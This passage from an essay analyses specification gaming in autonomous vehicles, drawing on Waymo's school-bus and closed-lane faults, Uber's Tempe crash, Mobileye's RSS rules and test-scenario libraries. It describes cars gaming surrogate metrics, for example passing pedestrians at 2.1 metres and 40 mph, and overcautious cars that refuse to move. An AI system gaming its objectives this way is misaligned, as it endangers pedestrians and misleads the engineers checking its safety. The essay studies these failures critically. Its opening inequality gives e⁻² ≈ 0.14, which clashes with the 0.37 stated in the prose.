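They prove that a car with a small accident probability *p* per trial can easily pass 1/*p* trials without an accident:

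(1 − *p*)^(1/*p*) ≥ e⁻² ≈ 0.14

If a car has a very small probability *p* of an accident in each trial, its chance of having no accidents in 1/*p* trials is about 0.37. A car that averages one accident per million trials therefore has more than a one-in-three chance of completing a million trials without an accident.

A software update can put the same mistake into thousands of cars at once. Waymo's August release reached most of its fleet in mid-September, and the first repairs went out on 5 November. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove roughly 14 million miles between those dates. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, which is at most about one per million miles, so a road test of 100,000 miles would probably have missed it.

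Managers also set targets that are not in any reward function. Uber wanted to carry paying passengers in Arizona by the end of 2018, according to Streetsblog (2018), citing Ars Technica. Passengers dislike sudden braking, so the deadline gave Uber a reason to reduce false alarms. There is no proof that the deadline led to the one-second pause, but the NTSB found that Uber's poor safety culture contributed to the crash. An investigator who examined only the code would have missed that part of the cause.

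### Measures that stand in for collisions

Because collisions are rare, companies and regulators also count more frequent events, such as near misses, disengagements and traffic violations. These *surrogate safety measures* provide evidence sooner, but they can become targets themselves.

A company can raise its miles per disengagement by choosing easier roads or by having its safety drivers wait longer before taking over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car can drive many miles without a disengagement on empty streets and still be unsafe in heavy traffic. They also doubt that near-accidents predict accidents in the rare, difficult cases that matter most.

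Suppose a company defines a near miss as passing within 2 metres of a pedestrian at more than 10 mph, and rewards its software for having fewer of them. The car could learn to pass people at 2.1 metres and 40 mph. The count would fall to zero, but pedestrians could be in more danger.

Citations depend on what the police notice and choose to enforce. Waymo linked 12 citations to its school-bus fault, but Austin's school district documented 19 incidents in that city alone. Stop-arm cameras on school buses can record violations that police miss. The absence of citations since March 2026 is encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence alongside a complete count from those cameras.

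A good overall safety record can hide a specific fault. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to The Robot Report. That figure could be accurate despite the fault, because encounters with stopped school buses make up a tiny share of all driving.

### Hard constraints

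One remedy is to forbid dangerous actions outright instead of giving them a penalty that other benefits can outweigh. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of mathematical rules that turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into conditions a planner must always satisfy. RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes a collision and can make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. The car could still be in a collision, since a car surrounded by others may be unable to escape one.

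At the crosswalk, a hard constraint has an advantage over repairs to individual metrics because the engineers don't need to know how their metric is related to collisions. If the car may not choose any manoeuvre with more than a 0.001 chance of hitting the pedestrian, proceeding (0.02) and aiming (0.30) are both forbidden. The car therefore yields, whether it is maximising seconds saved, a clear path or bumper contacts.

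They do need good estimates of those probabilities. In Tempe, Uber's software predicted until very late that the woman would stay out of the car's path, so a planner could have obeyed a rule against hitting her and still driven on. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose reducing such errors by having at least two independent systems detect each object. That would help with objects one sensor misses, but Uber's radar and lidar had both detected the woman. The software had difficulty classifying her and predicting her path.

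A company can also weaken a constraint by making the software less sensitive to hazards. Streetsblog mentions a report, based on two anonymous sources, that Uber had "tuned" its emergency braking to respond less to unidentified objects. If engineers trained perception and planning together to maximise speed, the software might learn to be less sensitive too, because the planner doesn't have to yield to a pedestrian the perception system hasn't detected. Training the perception system separately and scoring it only on accuracy would remove that incentive.

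The case for RSS rests mostly on proof. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that, with their rules, about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to check the sensing system to a standard that would otherwise require a billion hours. But the proof depends on their assumptions about sensor errors and about what counts as reasonable behaviour by other road users. Regulators would also have to help set some of the numbers in the rules. Stricter numbers would make the car safer but slower, so RSS would make the trade-off between speed and risk explicit without removing it.

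### Ranked objectives

Engineers can also rank a car's objectives, so that it uses a lower-ranked one only to choose between options that are equally good on every higher-ranked one. If avoiding collisions comes first and saving time second, the crosswalk car yields, because no amount of time saved can make up for a 0.02 chance of hitting someone.

Taken literally, this ranking would keep the car parked forever, since every trip carries some risk. Engineers can avoid this by treating all risks below a certain level as equal, for example one in a million per crossing, though somebody has to choose that level, as with the numbers in RSS. The car would then take the fastest option whenever every option was below that level.

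In its repairs, Waymo put staying stopped for a school bus above avoiding an obstruction, and gave construction zones more weight relative to other freeway hazards. School-bus and construction-zone violations continued, but this doesn't show that the new priorities were wrong. The January school-bus violation came from a human assistant's mistake, and some later freeway incidents may have involved cars that didn't recognise the closure and so couldn't give it the right priority.

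### Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

A useful test for the school-bus fault would have the car waiting where it appears to block a bus with its stop arm out. The car would then have to drive on to make room for the bus, but stay put to protect the children. An ordinary school-bus test wouldn't reveal the fault if the software didn't register the car as blocking the bus. Waymo would also have needed to repeat the test on the August release, because its earlier software had the same priorities and didn't show the fault.

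In *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025) propose a shared library of scenarios that set out what a reasonable self-driving car should do. One expert would build each set of scenarios and another would check it for gaps. They also suggest using language models to draft scenarios from accident reports, insurance claims and court cases, which a human expert would then check. Such a library could include scenarios based on the Austin incidents, which could be used to test every company's cars.

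Kraus and colleagues accept that no library of test scenarios can cover every situation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are more sceptical, because engineers may adjust the software to pass them without making it safer elsewhere. Keeping some scenarios secret and changing them regularly would make this harder. Even so, passing would be better evidence that engineers had fixed a known fault than that no unknown faults remained.

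Monitoring after release can find faults that nobody thought to test for. Waymo detected the first school-bus incident this way, but took 44 days to start installing a repair. The company then had to check whether the repair worked, which can be difficult when incidents are rare.

The closed-lane incidents show why. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. There had been eight incidents in the previous 37 days, or about 0.22 a day. If incidents were independent and the update had done nothing, the chance of a quiet period afterwards would have been

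P(no incidents in *t* days) = e^(−0.22*t*)

This gives 0.52 for three days, 0.21 for a week and 0.05 for two weeks. Waymo would have needed about two weeks without an incident to be reasonably confident that the update had helped, but three cars entered a closed lane on the third day. The incidents also tended to come in groups, such as the seven on one day in May, so two weeks without one would have been weaker evidence than the formula implies.

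In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman questions whether Waymo checks its quick repairs well enough. He also asks whether end-to-end machine learning has made faults harder to fix, and whether the company has made other quick repairs that the public doesn't know about. These are questions, not findings, but a regulator could answer the last one by requiring companies to report every safety-related update and the number of incidents before and after it.

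A company can keep its cars out of the places where they fail while engineers work out whether perception or priorities are to blame. Waymo did this with freeways and flood-prone roads. The restriction makes the cars less useful, but it protects people in the meantime.

### Cars that stay put

A car can also fail by being too cautious, like the simulated car that hardly moved because its only training signal was a penalty for collisions. If the designers wanted the car to provide transport, this is also specification gaming, even though the car hasn't hit anyone.

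A large collision penalty can have the same effect at an empty crossing. If one collision counts as much as two million seconds of delay, the figure used earlier, then saving six seconds justifies a collision risk of at most 6/2,000,000, or three in a million. If the software can't rule out a hidden pedestrian with that much confidence, the car stops even when nobody is there.

Engineers could also count the delay to other people. If ten cars are queuing behind and each car has one occupant, a six-second stop delays people by 66 seconds in total, and the acceptable risk rises to 33 in a million. But the car would then put pedestrians at more risk whenever there was a queue behind it. It would usually be better for the car to creep forward until it could see whether anyone was there.

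Stopping can also be dangerous. Kraus and colleagues compare two imaginary scenes in which a child runs into the road after a ball. They use a legal formula that treats a precaution as reasonable if its burden is less than the probability of harm times the loss.

| Scene | Burden of stopping abruptly | Expected loss from not stopping | Reasonable to stop abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet residential street | 28,000 | 1,162,965 | yes |
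| Busy highway | 1,878,000 | 868,190 | no |

On the highway, the burden of stopping includes injuries to the passengers when the car behind hits theirs. The figures are only illustrative, and a car that slowed down early might avoid harming either the pedestrian or the passengers. But a rule that always rewards stopping wouldn't account for the traffic behind.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also want to avoid overly defensive driving, because it confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. Waymo's rule about priority vehicles was meant to keep its cars from blocking traffic, but in the school-bus incidents it led them to drive past children they should have waited for. Engineers who add a rule to prevent one failure therefore need to test the situations where it could cause the opposite one.

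### Gaming without an intention to harm

A car can game its specification without intending to hurt anyone. The Waymos that drove past stopped school buses did so to get out of the way, so an investigator who looked only for an aim to hit children would have found no fault with them.

Investigators would do better to ask what the car ranks above the safe action, and in which situations. It may be something that looks harmless or even considerate, such as a smoother ride or keeping out of a bus's way. Engineers could easily overlook it if they checked only metrics that obviously rose with collisions.

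Calling a car's behaviour specification gaming doesn't settle how much its developers are to blame. Tesla deliberately programmed its cars to roll through stop signs, so that wasn't gaming. Waymo's cars came closer to gaming when they passed school buses, because the company hadn't wanted them to. But once Waymo's engineers had found the cause in October 2025, leaving the priorities unchanged would also have been a deliberate choice. NHTSA can act without settling any of this, because a recall depends on whether the vehicle has a safety defect, whatever the car or its makers intended.
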